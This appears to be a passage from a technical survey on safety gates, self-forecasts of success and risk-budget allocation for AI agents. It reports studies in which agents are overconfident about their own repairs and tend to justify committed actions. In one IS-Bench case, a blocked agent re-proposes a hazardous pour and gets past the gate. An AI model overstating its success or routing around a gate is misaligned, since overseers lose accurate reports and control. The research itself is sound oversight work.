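All three agents scored safest when the risk forecasts were reversed. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a gate using reversed forecasts probably blocks most of them, and an agent that can hardly act breaks few rules. A high safety score alone is therefore not evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

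When unrelated text replaced the explanations in the forecasts, Qwen's safety score was 3.5 points higher than with normal forecasts, and its completion score was 10.5 points lower. GLM showed the same pattern with three of the damaged versions of the explanations, while Gemini did worse on both measures. The forecasts still included the risk judgement, so Qwen and GLM seem to have stayed safe because they were blocked, and to have needed the explanation mainly to find another way to finish the task.

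This matters more for an allocator than for a gate. A gate can look effective by blocking too much, but an allocator has to decide which action gets the $5 check and how much to deduct for each one, and both decisions depend entirely on the forecast for that action. Suppose the shop can afford to check 100 of its 1,000 logged changes. If the forecasts were shuffled among the changes, the shop would still spend $500 but would check only 2 of the 20 bad changes on average. With a perfect ranking, it would check all 20. Shuffling is also an easy test, because an allocator that does just as well with shuffled forecasts gains nothing from their content.

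Gemini's safety score was 10 points higher when it saw real sandbox results than when it saw forecasts, and it completed slightly more of its work. Qwen and GLM did no better on safety with real results than with forecasts. Every model still committed violations, partly because testing one action in a sandbox does not reveal what the agent will do several actions later.

Risk estimates can also change for reasons unrelated to the hazard. In one IS-Bench run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching the strip off, which the simulator didn't allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor still identified the strip as live but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, partly because the task required pouring. The agent poured and failed the safety check. A budget based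 on this score would have deducted less for the second attempt than for the first.

### Agents predicting their own success

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that typically involve several files. A second copy of each model then estimated the probability that the first copy's repair had succeeded. It could read the code but not run it or see the test results.

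The copy gave its estimate before the attempt, during it, or after seeing the finished repair. In another version, Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs in the repair before answering. The table gives the average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

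| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini predicted that it would succeed 77% of the time, but it succeeded 22% of the time. The overconfidence is far too large and consistent to be due to sampling chance, but the AUROC figures are much less certain. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC of 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so its forecasts could be no better than chance or moderately useful.

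Seeing the finished repair didn't improve the models' estimates. All three were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures before seeing it, although none of the differences is statistically significant. A plausible repair may make a model more confident even when the repair is wrong. On a task in the web browser qutebrowser, one model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of a setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a tidy-looking repair, which failed.

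Falling confidence during the task was no more informative. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's from 67% to 47%, but it fell in both successful and failed runs. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so an allocator that added computation where Claude's confidence fell fastest would have tended to favour the runs that needed it less. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first quarter to 0.64 at the halfway point.

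Asking the models to look for bugs made all of them less overconfident, but raised the cost per repair from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount on good repairs (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points), so the request didn't make it better at telling them apart. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad repairs and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. These gaps suggest that the two models were detecting bad repairs, but neither gap is statistically significant.

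Consulting several models did little to prevent wrong predictions. Before the attempts, all three models predicted the same outcome, pass or fail, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those unanimous predictions were correct. An allocator that treated agreement between models as a sign of low uncertainty would have been most confident in predictions that were usually wrong.

The estimated probability of success is useful for deciding where to allocate computation, but it is a poor measure of the harm an agent could cause, which an action budget must also account for. A failed repair that nobody installs does no harm, for example, and an agent can complete a task while leaking a customer's data.

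### Why rescaling cannot supply a ranking

Overconfidence is easy to correct when there are records of past outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated probabilities into corrected ones, to GPT's probability estimates for its finished repairs. This reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug hunt lowered it only to 0.30.

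Scaling, however, leaves the AUROC at 0.58, because the fitted curve always rises and so keeps the repairs' estimates in the same order. When that order contains almost no information, the corrected probabilities can match the observed frequencies only if they are close to the average success rate of 35%. GPT then resembles the shop's Forecaster A, in that the total charge would be about right but the allocator could hardly tell one repair from another.

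Better discrimination would let the shop's 100 checks cover more of its 20 bad changes. If the risk scores of good and bad changes follow two bell curves of equal width, checking the 100 riskiest-looking changes would cover about 3 of the bad ones at an AUROC of 0.58 and about 11 at 0.85. Checking 100 changes at random would cover 2 on average.

### Results on other and newer models

Agents can reach an AUROC of 0.85, but perhaps only at the end of a task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and two versions of Qwen3.5, on 646 research questions, most of which required long web searches. The models stated their confidence at every step. At the final step, their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the task, none of the signals they tried, including measures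 based on the models' token probabilities, exceeded 0.60.

They attribute the difference to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, the question set whose answers were the hardest of the three to find by searching, the agent dropped its line of search and started another at least once in 87% of runs. Confidence in an abandoned search has little to do with the final answer. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions leave lasting changes and agents switch less often, the AUROC for three of the models was 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. These agents could run commands and see what happened, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' assessors could only read. This may explain much of the gap between the two sets of results.

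A good warning at the end of a run comes too late if the agent has already sent forty emails, but it is enough for an agent that only reads web pages, because that agent can start again.

These models are still overconfident. Halfway through the research questions, their average confidence was 77% and their success rate was 31%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found confidence above the success rate with all three prompting methods it compared, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking.

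Newer commercial models also misjudge how long a task will take them. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to predict their own running times, and most of the predictions were too high. An allocator that used these predictions without adjusting them would often set aside more time than the task needed.

### Training an agent on what happened

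None of the models above had special training in predicting their own results for these tests. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, supplied it to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step the agent chose an action and stated its confidence, *c*, that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each task. Once an attempt was over, training rewarded each step's confidence by the formula

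reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent earns the most on average by stating the true probability. If the true chance is 20%, saying 20% earns 0.84 on average and saying 90% earns 0.35.

Four variants of this training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Hathidara notes that much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Always predicting 5.7% would give a calibration error near zero and an average squared error of 0.054, while the trained agents' average squared errors were between 0.044 and 0.054.

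The agent also improved at discrimination, the harder test of telling successful attempts from failed ones. Training raised the AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the variant. Training that rewarded only the correct format for stating confidence raised it to 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence scores, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training.

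The agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training brought no detectable gain in ALFWorld. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training brought a gain in the first few steps, but it disappeared over the full attempt. An allocator could use such estimates to send more computation to difficult tasks, but they would be less reliable for choosing between two plans for the same task. Over whole attempts, simply counting the steps taken so far predicted failure at least as well as the trained confidence did, because failed attempts tend to run longer, but the count is useless at the start, when a warning would help most.

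This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from small models in simple environments. A version with 14 billion parameters improved less, from 0.70 to 0.73, and live tests on a simulated shopping site were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded.

### Why forecasts of public events look better

Language models do far better on questions about the world at large. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a tournament in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions about future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar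 conclusion in July 2026 about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although it had to extrapolate from human forecasts last collected in 2024.

The age of the models explains little of the difference from Kaddour and colleagues' results. Kaddour and colleagues published during Metaculus's spring tournament, which ran from January to April 2026, and the professionals' lead in that tournament was already down to 1.25 points.

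The results differ partly because they were measured against different standards. The tournament bots tied with professionals on questions that people also find hard, whereas Kaddour and colleagues compared the models' estimates with actual outcomes. Nobody knows how well professional programmers would have predicted the same repairs. The tie also applies only to the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

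A coding agent that reviews its own repair is also in a different position from a bot that predicts an election, because the bot had no part in running the campaign. The agent is looking for mistakes that the same model has just missed, since it would presumably have corrected any it noticed. Public events also come with news coverage and a history of similar cases, while a fault in one company's code may have neither.

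Finally, the best bots use more than a prompted language model. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes developers who combine models from different companies and rerun their systems on past events, using only the information available at the time, to learn from the errors. The shop could copy some of this by having a separate model make the forecast and testing that model on the log of old database changes. It would have less to learn from, though, because its log of 1,000 changes contains only 20 failures, while the spring tournament alone scored 297 questions.

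## Dividing one limit among steps and subsystems

Suppose the shop's agent must move the customer records into a new database table, and the shop will accept a 1% chance that the move fails. That 1% is a risk allowance, the total probability of failure that a principal permits over a whole plan. The plan has several steps that could each fail, so the allocator must decide how much of the 1% each step may use. The same problem arises when several subsystems or agents share one limit.

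Most of the methods come from route planning for vehicles, spacecraft and robots, and the evidence for them is mainly proofs and simulations. None of the experiments used language-model agents. The methods take the risk estimates as given, so wrong estimates lead them to divide the limit wrongly.

### Limits that add up to the total

The simplest approach is to give each step its own limit and make the limits add up to 1%. This keeps the whole plan within its allowance because of Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

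P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

Suppose a three-step plan is run 10,000 times, and the first step fails in 50 runs, the second in 30 and the third in 20. That makes 100 step failures. Some runs may contain more than one of them, so the plan fails in at most 100 runs, or 1%. This limit holds however the failures are related.

The probability estimated for each step must account for earlier steps. For example, creating a public link to a folder is riskier if an earlier step put an internal file in it.

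Adding the limits is conservative because it counts a run with several failures more than once. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013) calculate how much of the allowance this leaves unused in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*. Take ten steps that each have a 0.1% chance of failing. If no two of them can fail in the same run, the plan's failure probability is 1%, which uses the whole allowance. If the failures are independent, it is 0.996%. If a single cause makes all ten fail together, it is only 0.1%, and nine-tenths of the allowance goes unused.

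Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are close to the first case, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle doesn't usually hit another. Software agents may often be closer to the last case. If the agent has misread the layout of the customer table, every step that relies on that layout can fail together.

A shared cause also changes how much a failed run costs. Suppose each failed step loses $40,000. The expected loss is $400 whether the ten steps fail independently or together, but if they fail together, failed runs are about a tenth as common and each one loses $400,000. Under an allowance for the probability of any failure, the shared cause would look about ten times safer. A shop that couldn't survive a $400,000 loss therefore needs a separate limit on what it can lose in one run.

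### Moving slack between steps

Equal shares are easy to set, but taking risk is more useful at some steps than at others. Ono and colleagues illustrate this with a racing car that must keep its chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. The driver keeps some distance from the wall to allow for steering errors. Going closer shortens the route at a corner but not on a straight, so the driver should use most of the allowed risk at the corners.

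Most of the risk allotted to the straights can be moved to other stretches of road by adding a few centimetres of margin on the straights. If the car's position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a 1% chance of touching the wall requires a margin of 23 cm, a 0.1% chance requires 31 cm, and a 0.01% chance requires 37 cm. Moving nine-tenths of a stretch's share of the risk elsewhere therefore adds 6 to 8 cm to its margin in this range.

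Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, introduced a procedure in 2008 that finds such transfers automatically. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, use a version with these steps:

1. Give every step of the plan an equal share, and find the best plan within those limits.
2. Calculate how much risk that plan runs at each step. Some steps will be at their limits, and others will be below them.
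3. Lower the limit of each step that is below it, part of the way towards the risk the step actually runs.
4. Divide the risk this frees equally among the steps that are at their limits.
5. Find the best plan within the new limits, and repeat until another round brings almost no improvement.

A round can't make the plan worse. The current plan already meets the lowered limits, and raising the other limits only adds options.

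Suppose that backing up the shop's old table and switching over to the new one each carry a 0.05% risk whatever the agent does. Converting the addresses and merging duplicate customers are faster but riskier in larger batches, so the agent uses all the risk allowed for these two steps. If each round closes half the gap between a step's limit and its actual risk, the limits change as follows.

| Step | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
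|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the old table | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.075% | 0.05% |
| Convert the addresses | 0.25% | 0.35% | 0.40% | 0.425% | 0.45% |
| Merge duplicate customers | 0.25% | 0.35% | 0.40% | 0.425% | 0.45% |
| Switch to the new table | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.075% | 0.05% |

The total stays at 1% throughout, but the two steps in the middle end up with nearly twice as much risk to use.

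Pilipovsky and Tsiotras simulated a spacecraft docking with another while staying inside a set corridor, and allowed a 3% total chance of leaving the corridor. When they divided that 3% equally among the steps, the actual chance was 1.23%, because many steps carried less risk than their share allowed. Optimising the shares raised the actual chance to 2.998%.

The optimised plan used the risk allowance almost exactly, which made the spacecraft more than twice as likely to leave the corridor. The quantity it was minimising, which depended on thrust and distance from the target, fell only slightly. Iterative allocation does not penalise risk below the limit, so a principal who moves from equal to optimised shares should expect more failures and may want to lower the limit at the same time.

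The procedure also needs a starting plan that meets every limit, which may not be available for a hard problem. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) therefore moves slack to the steps that exceed their limits. Dai, Schaffert and colleagues tested this on a simulated seven-joint robot arm, with 500 reaching tasks in each of two tabletop scenes and a 10% limit on the chance of collision. They ran each plan 100 times with random errors and counted it as within the limit if at most 15 runs ended in a collision.

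By that standard, 88% of the plans met the limit in one scene and 82% in the other. The plans that met it collided in only about 0.1% of runs, so they were far more cautious than the limit required. The other plans collided in about 88% of runs, more often than the plans the robot would have followed without any risk limit. Dai and colleagues think the likely reason is that moving the arm away from one obstacle pushed it into another. Separate shares can't represent cases like this, where lowering the risk of one step raises the risk of another.

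### One price for risk

Economics offers a more general way to describe the best division. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of the limit that goes to part *i*, and let *V*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) be the value that part can produce with it. If the total limit is *B*, the allocator's problem is to

maximise *V*₁(*x*₁) + … + *V*ₙ(*x*ₙ), subject to *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ ≤ *B*

When a risk limit is divided in the best way, allowing slightly more risk would add the same value in every part that has a share. If it would add more value in one part than in another, the allocator could raise the total by moving some of the allowed risk to the first part from the second. This common marginal value is the shadow price of the limit, usually written λ. A part gets no share if even its first unit of risk would add less value than λ. The same condition applies when the limited resource is computation.

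Suppose the shop has a 1% allowance to divide among customer emails, refunds and database changes. A subsystem with a share of *x* percentage points produces *k*√*x* thousand dollars of value, where *k* is 1 for emails, 2 for refunds and 3 for database changes, so each extra bit of risk is worth less than the one before. The marginal value is *k*/(2√*x*), which is equal across subsystems when √*x* is proportional to *k*. The shares are then in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9.

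| Subsystem | Equal share | Value | Marginal value per point | Best share | Value | Marginal value per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.333% | $577 | $866 | 0.071% | $267 | $1,871 |
| Refunds | 0.333% | $1,155 | $1,732 | 0.286% | $1,069 | $1,871 |
| Database changes | 0.333% | $1,732 | $2,598 | 0.643% | $2,405 | $1,871 |

The best division gives database changes nine times as much risk as emails, but it raises the total by only 8%, from $3,464 to about $3,742. When returns diminish this smoothly, equal shares are a reasonable starting point.

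The shadow price, $1,871 per percentage point, helps the shop judge the limit. If a failure costs $40,000, another percentage point of risk adds $400 to the expected loss, which is less than the shadow price. The shop may still want to keep the 1% limit because it can't afford to lose $40,000, but it knows what that caution costs. In the docking example, the shadow price was evidently low, since a large increase in risk produced only a small saving.

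A price also lets the allocator find the best division without knowing how each subsystem works. The allocator sets a price, and each subsystem reports how much risk it would use at that price. At $1,000 per point, the shop's three subsystems would use 3.5% in total, which exceeds the 1% allowance. At $2,000, they would use 0.875%, which leaves some of the allowance unused. The allocator tries prices between these two until the total reaches 1%, at $1,871.

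Economists call this process tâtonnement. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2010) applies it to agents that share one limit on the probability of failure, and uses a standard numerical search to find the right price quickly. Its tests were also simulations.

The rule of equal marginal values fails when marginal returns increase instead of diminishing. If the three subsystems produce *kx*² thousand dollars, their marginal values are equal when emails get 0.545%, refunds 0.273% and database changes 0.182%. That division produces $545, the lowest total of any full division of the 1%. Equal shares produce $667, and giving everything to database changes produces $3,000.

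Route planners have a similar problem with obstacles. A vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but a compromise between two good routes may lead straight into it. A planner that adjusts its route gradually can therefore get stuck on the worse side. Ono and colleagues' planner searches through the combinations of sides and, for each one it can't rule out, solves a simpler problem in which the sides are fixed. This takes more computation, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of obstacles.

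### Tasks that need different amounts as they unfold

So far each part of the plan has had a fixed share, but an agent often can't tell how much a task will need until it is under way. A Markov decision process describes such a task as a series of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which brings some reward and leads to the next state with known probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on the total cost of the actions in a run, averaged over many runs.

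A limit on average cost can guarantee a bound on the probability of failure if each failure counts as a cost of 1. Ono and colleagues object that a limit on an average can't guarantee such a bound, but with this choice the average cost is the expected number of failures. By Boole's inequality, the probability of any failure is no higher than that, so keeping the average cost at or below 0.01 keeps the failure probability at or below 1%. Ono used this conversion in a planner for space exploration. The planner multiplies failures by a weight, adds them to the cost it minimizes, and searches for the weight that meets the limit. The test problems included simulated landings on Mars and the Moon.

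A constrained Markov decision process requires a budget set in advance, so it does not help an allocator that is still choosing the budgets. *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) addresses this with the budgeted Markov decision process, which gives the value of a task at every possible budget. The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. For each state and action, it subtracts what the action uses from the budget and divides the remainder among the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

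For example, suppose a database task has an average of $10 to spend on checking. A quick scan costs $1 and finds something suspicious one time in ten. If it does, the task can spend $45 on a full investigation, and if it doesn't, $5 on routine checks. The average cost is $1 + 10% × $45 + 90% × $5, or $10, although the task sometimes costs $46.

The method also lets the agent choose at random. If an investigation costs $40 and nothing cheaper is useful, the agent can investigate half the time on a task with a $20 budget and get half the value on average. Random choices like this fill the gaps between useful budgets, so each extra dollar adds no more value on average than the one before. This solves the problem of growing returns, but only if the principal accepts a budget that holds on average. A customer whose records went unchecked because of a random choice might still object.

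Once the allocator has a value curve for every task, it cuts each curve into straight segments, ranks all the segments by value gained per dollar, and funds them in order until the money runs out. Each curve gets flatter as the budget rises, so a task's best segments always come first. Boutilier and Lu show that this greedy method finds the best division of an average budget when the tasks affect each other only by drawing on the same money.

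The test case was advertising, where the budget was money and each task was a customer who might buy something after seeing enough ads. Dividing a budget among 1,000 customers took about 1.5 milliseconds. Calculating the value curves took much longer. For a model with 15 customer states, an exact solution took 18 minutes and a close approximation took 29 seconds. For a model with about 452,000 states, built from a large advertiser's records, each backward step took 19 minutes.

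When the 1,000 customers started in a variety of states, greedy division produced 8% to 13% more value than equal shares in the small model. In the large model, the advantage was at most 6.5%.

Boutilier and Lu also compared three ways of enforcing the budget after the greedy division. The first let spending on a customer vary as long as it met the budget on average, the second redivided the remaining money at every step, and the third held spending close to each customer's original share. The table shows the value each produced.

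| Model and total budget | Held on average | Divided again at every step | Held for each customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 1,000 | 8,210 | 8,579 | 4,106 |
| Small, 2,000 | 10,905 | 11,019 | 4,429 |
| Small, 5,000 | 15,692 | 15,658 | 5,270 |
| Small, 10,000 | 18,110 | 17,942 | 6,329 |
| Large, 15 | 113,358 | 99,236 | 112,879 |
| Large, 25 | 157,228 | 142,047 | 157,442 |

In the small model, limiting every customer to a fixed share of the budget lost at least half of the value, because some customers needed far more than their share and others needed almost none. But a budget that holds on average can still be exceeded in a single campaign. This happened in 13 of 30 simulated campaigns with the small model, by as much as 11.7%. Dividing the money again at every step prevented any overspending in 100 trials, with almost no loss of value.

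The result differed in the large model, where dividing the money again still prevented overspending but reduced the value by 10% to 12%, which was worse than equal shares without reallocation. Fixed shares did about as well as flexible ones, probably because the ads in this model had little influence on what customers did. An operator would have to test both methods on its own tasks before choosing one.

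An advertiser can probably tolerate overspending by a tenth, but the shop may not be able to if its budget is for exposure. The results also depend on the tasks being independent, so that high and low costs tend to cancel out. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 of the database tasks described above, with a total budget of $10,000. If one faulty software update makes all the scans look suspicious on the same day, the tasks will cost $46,000.

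### Keeping track of risk over time

Agents usually replan as they go, and this can make them exceed a risk limit even when each plan stays within it. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a racetrack with two sharp curves, where the driver may take at most a 10% risk of crashing over the whole track. Driving fast through either curve carries a 10% risk, and driving slowly carries none.

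Suppose a driver must keep the total chance of a crash on two curves to 10%, and taking either curve fast carries a 10% chance. The driver plans to take the first curve fast and the second slowly, which meets the limit. But if the driver gets through the first curve and then replans with a new 10% limit, the new plan allows taking the second curve fast too. The total chance of a crash is then 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%. In general, if each plan looks *N* steps ahead and replanning restores the full limit, the total risk can reach *N* times the intended amount.

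The remedy is to deduct risk from the budget as the agent takes it. The planner that Huang and colleagues developed for autonomous trucks starts with a risk budget and looks for the best route whose total risk fits within it. After the truck carries out the first step, the planner deducts that step's risk from the budget, even if nothing went wrong. On the racetrack, the first curve would use up the whole budget, and the car would have to take the second one slowly.

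At every step, the planner also reserves enough of the budget to cover the risk of a collision during an emergency stop. If no route fits within the remaining budget, the truck brakes. Huang and colleagues prove that the total chance of a collision stays within the budget if the planner's predictions of other vehicles are correct and the truck starts in a situation it can handle.

In the first simulation, a vehicle had to cross the path of another vehicle that was turning left, with the chance of a collision limited to 1%. Each planner made 1,000 attempts.

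| Planner | Collisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no replanning | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replanning with a fresh limit | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replanning with optimistic forecasts | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The risk-budget planner used its full allowance, and its cost was only 0.6% and 2.7% lower than those of the two other planners that stayed within the limit. Replanning with a fresh limit didn't lead to excess risk here, as it had on the racetrack, because this scene contained only one dangerous moment.

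The second simulation had three vehicles and a limit of one in a million. Planning with the risk budget gave a cost-function value 9.6% lower than replanning with a fresh limit. None of the planners had a collision in 1,000 attempts, but that is too few to test whether a planner meets a one-in-a-million limit. The argument that the risk-budget planner meets it depends on the proof and on the accuracy of the predictions. Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a real truck, with simulated vehicles as the obstacles, and it stayed within its budget in the few runs they report.

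An emergency stop works well as a safe default for a truck, partly because the planner counts a stationary truck as safe even if another vehicle could hit it. The shop's agent may have no such default. If it stops halfway through moving the customer records, some orders may go to the old table and some to the new one. At every stage of the move, the allocator would have to estimate the risk of undoing it and reserve that much of the allowance.

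### Moving risk between agents

The last case is a group of agents that draw on one limit at the same time. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) studies robots that have to reach their goals without colliding. Each robot can take a short route close to obstacles or a longer one that keeps its distance. The robots start with equal shares of the total risk, and the planner changes the shares whenever a robot can't find a route within its share.

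One of the two methods compared for dividing a risk limit among robots is a surplus-deficit scheme called EQUIRIS, which finds the safest possible route for every robot. A robot has a deficit if its share of the risk is too small for that route, and a surplus if its share is larger than it needs. If the surpluses cover the deficits, the scheme transfers just enough risk to the robots with deficits, taking it from the others in a fixed order. If they don't, it gives up on that set of routes.

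In the shop, three agents might start with 0.4% each. The database agent needs at least 0.6%, the refund agent 0.2% and the email agent 0.3%. The database agent's deficit is 0.2%, and a transfer can cover it because the refund agent has a surplus of 0.2% and the email agent 0.1%. If the refund agent comes first in the order, it loses its whole surplus and the email agent loses nothing, even if the email agent had less use for the risk.

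The market scheme, called WALRIS, takes those uses into account by setting a price on risk. Each robot chooses the route that minimizes length plus price times risk. The price rises when the robots' combined risk exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit. The scheme keeps the best set of routes it finds within the limit. To save time, each robot considers only its current share of the risk, a slightly larger share and a slightly smaller one, and the price changes at most 20 times.

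Parimi and Williams generated 1,500 problems with 5 or 10 robots, some on a simple map and others in simulated indoor scenes that the robots saw through cameras. They set the tightest budget for each problem at the lowest total risk that any set of routes could have on the planner's map. With that budget, the surplus-deficit scheme solved 74% of problems on the simple map and 76% in the indoor scenes, and the market scheme did better. Both schemes almost always succeeded once the budget was slightly looser. The market scheme also found shorter routes at medium and high budgets.

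Reallocation mattered far more than the starting shares. The robots failed at every budget level when their shares were equal and fixed, because at least one robot always needed more than its share. Three ways of setting the starting shares led to nearly the same results once reallocation could correct them.

Neither scheme is certain to find a workable division when one exists. The surplus-deficit scheme stops if its first transfer fails. The market scheme can miss good divisions because each robot considers so few alternatives, and sometimes no price works. Suppose two agents share a 1% limit, and each has a job worth $900 that requires a 0.6% risk. At any price below $1,500 per percentage point, both choose to do their jobs, for a total risk of 1.2%. Above that price, neither does. The best solution is for one agent to do its job while the other waits, but identical agents make the same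 choice when they face the same price.

The risk in these experiments was also a score rather than a probability. The score rose as a robot came closer to an obstacle, and the planner added up these scores, so the budget limited how much time the robots spent near obstacles and how closely they passed them. Boole's inequality applies to probabilities, not to these scores, so the shop would need to convert each agent's score into a probability of failure before it could use either scheme to enforce a 1% allowance.

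## Deciding how much computation a risky decision deserves

The methods above divide a limit that somebody has already set, but an agent also has to decide how much of its compute budget a single decision deserves, since it could always run one more simulation or ask another model to review its plan. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that an agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act. A computation's value is the expected gain from the better decision it leads to, minus the value of the time and compute it uses.

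### What the $5 check is worth

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation *c* for an agent with beliefs *b* as

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max E(*U* | *b*′) − max E(*U* | *b*)] − cost(*c*)

Here *b*′ stands for the agent's beliefs after the computation, and *U* is the utility of an action. Each "max" picks the action that looks best under those beliefs, and the outer average covers every result the computation might give.

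For the shop's database change, the best action before the check is to leave the database alone, which is worth $0. The check's net value is therefore the full $405 from the opening example.

The change is worth making if its probability of failure is below about 1.23%, where the average gain equals the average loss. The initial estimate of 2% is too high, but a passed check lowers it to 0.2%, so the agent goes ahead. The same calculation gives very different results for other probabilities.

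| Failure probability | Expected loss if unchecked | Best choice without the check | Net value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $4 | Make the change | −$1.40 |
| 0.1% | $40 | Make the change | $31 |
| 1% | $400 | Make the change | $355 |
| 2% | $800 | Decline | $405 |
| 5% | $2,000 | Decline | $270 |
| 15% | $6,000 | Decline | −$5 |

In the first three rows, the agent would make the change even without the check, so the check helps only by preventing losses. It catches 90% of failures that cost $40,000 each, which saves an average of $36,000 times the failure probability. That exceeds $5 once the probability is above about 0.014%. In the next two rows, the agent would decline without the check, so the check helps by allowing changes that would have worked. This benefit shrinks as failure becomes more likely and is gone when the failure probability reaches 11%.

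The last row has the highest expected loss in the table, but the check would be a waste of money there. Passing it would lower the estimate from 15% to 1.7%, which is still above 1.23%, so the agent would decline whatever the check found. High stakes alone therefore don't justify extra computation, even for an action that the shop must take regardless. If its old database provider closes at midnight, a forecast that the move will fail is useful only if it leads the shop to do something differently, such as make an extra backup.

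These figures don't include the check's effect on the action budget. For the change with a 1% failure probability, the check cuts the expected loss charged to that budget from $400 to $40. If the shop could earn 10 cents elsewhere with each dollar of the budget (the budget's shadow price), the $360 freed by the check would add $36 to the check's value.

### Dividing time among modules

The shop either buys the check or doesn't, but a planner or simulator can usually run for as long as the allocator allows. An anytime algorithm can give an answer whenever someone stops it, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. Its performance profile gives the expected answer quality for each running time. Engineers can measure this profile by running the algorithm on sample problems and recording the answer quality at regular intervals.

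Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein used these profiles to divide time among modules that depend on one another. Their example is a system that diagnoses a patient and then plans a therapy. Even a good therapy planner can't do much with a wrong diagnosis, so its profile has to depend on the quality of its input as well as its running time. The allocator has to judge each division of time by the final result, because a module can keep improving its own answer long after the time would do more good in another module.

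Suppose such a system has six minutes, and a wrong diagnosis never leads to a cure. The numbers below are made up. The last column is for a case in which every wrong diagnosis also does harm that counts twice as much as a cure.

| Minutes on diagnosis / therapy | Diagnosis is right | Therapy works if diagnosis is right | Cures per 100 patients | Cures minus harm per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
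| 1 / 5 | 60% | 84% | 50 | −30 |
| 2 / 4 | 80% | 76% | 61 | 21 |
| 3 / 3 | 86% | 65% | 56 | 28 |
| 4 / 2 | 90% | 50% | 45 | 25 |
| 5 / 1 | 92% | 30% | 28 | 12 |

Diagnosis should get two minutes if only cures count and three if a wrong diagnosis also does harm, even though neither module's profile has changed. In an agent, the world model corresponds to diagnosis and the planner to therapy. An allocator that only maximizes the number of completed tasks will tend to give the world model too little time when the model's mistakes cause damage.

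### Deciding how much to think also takes thought

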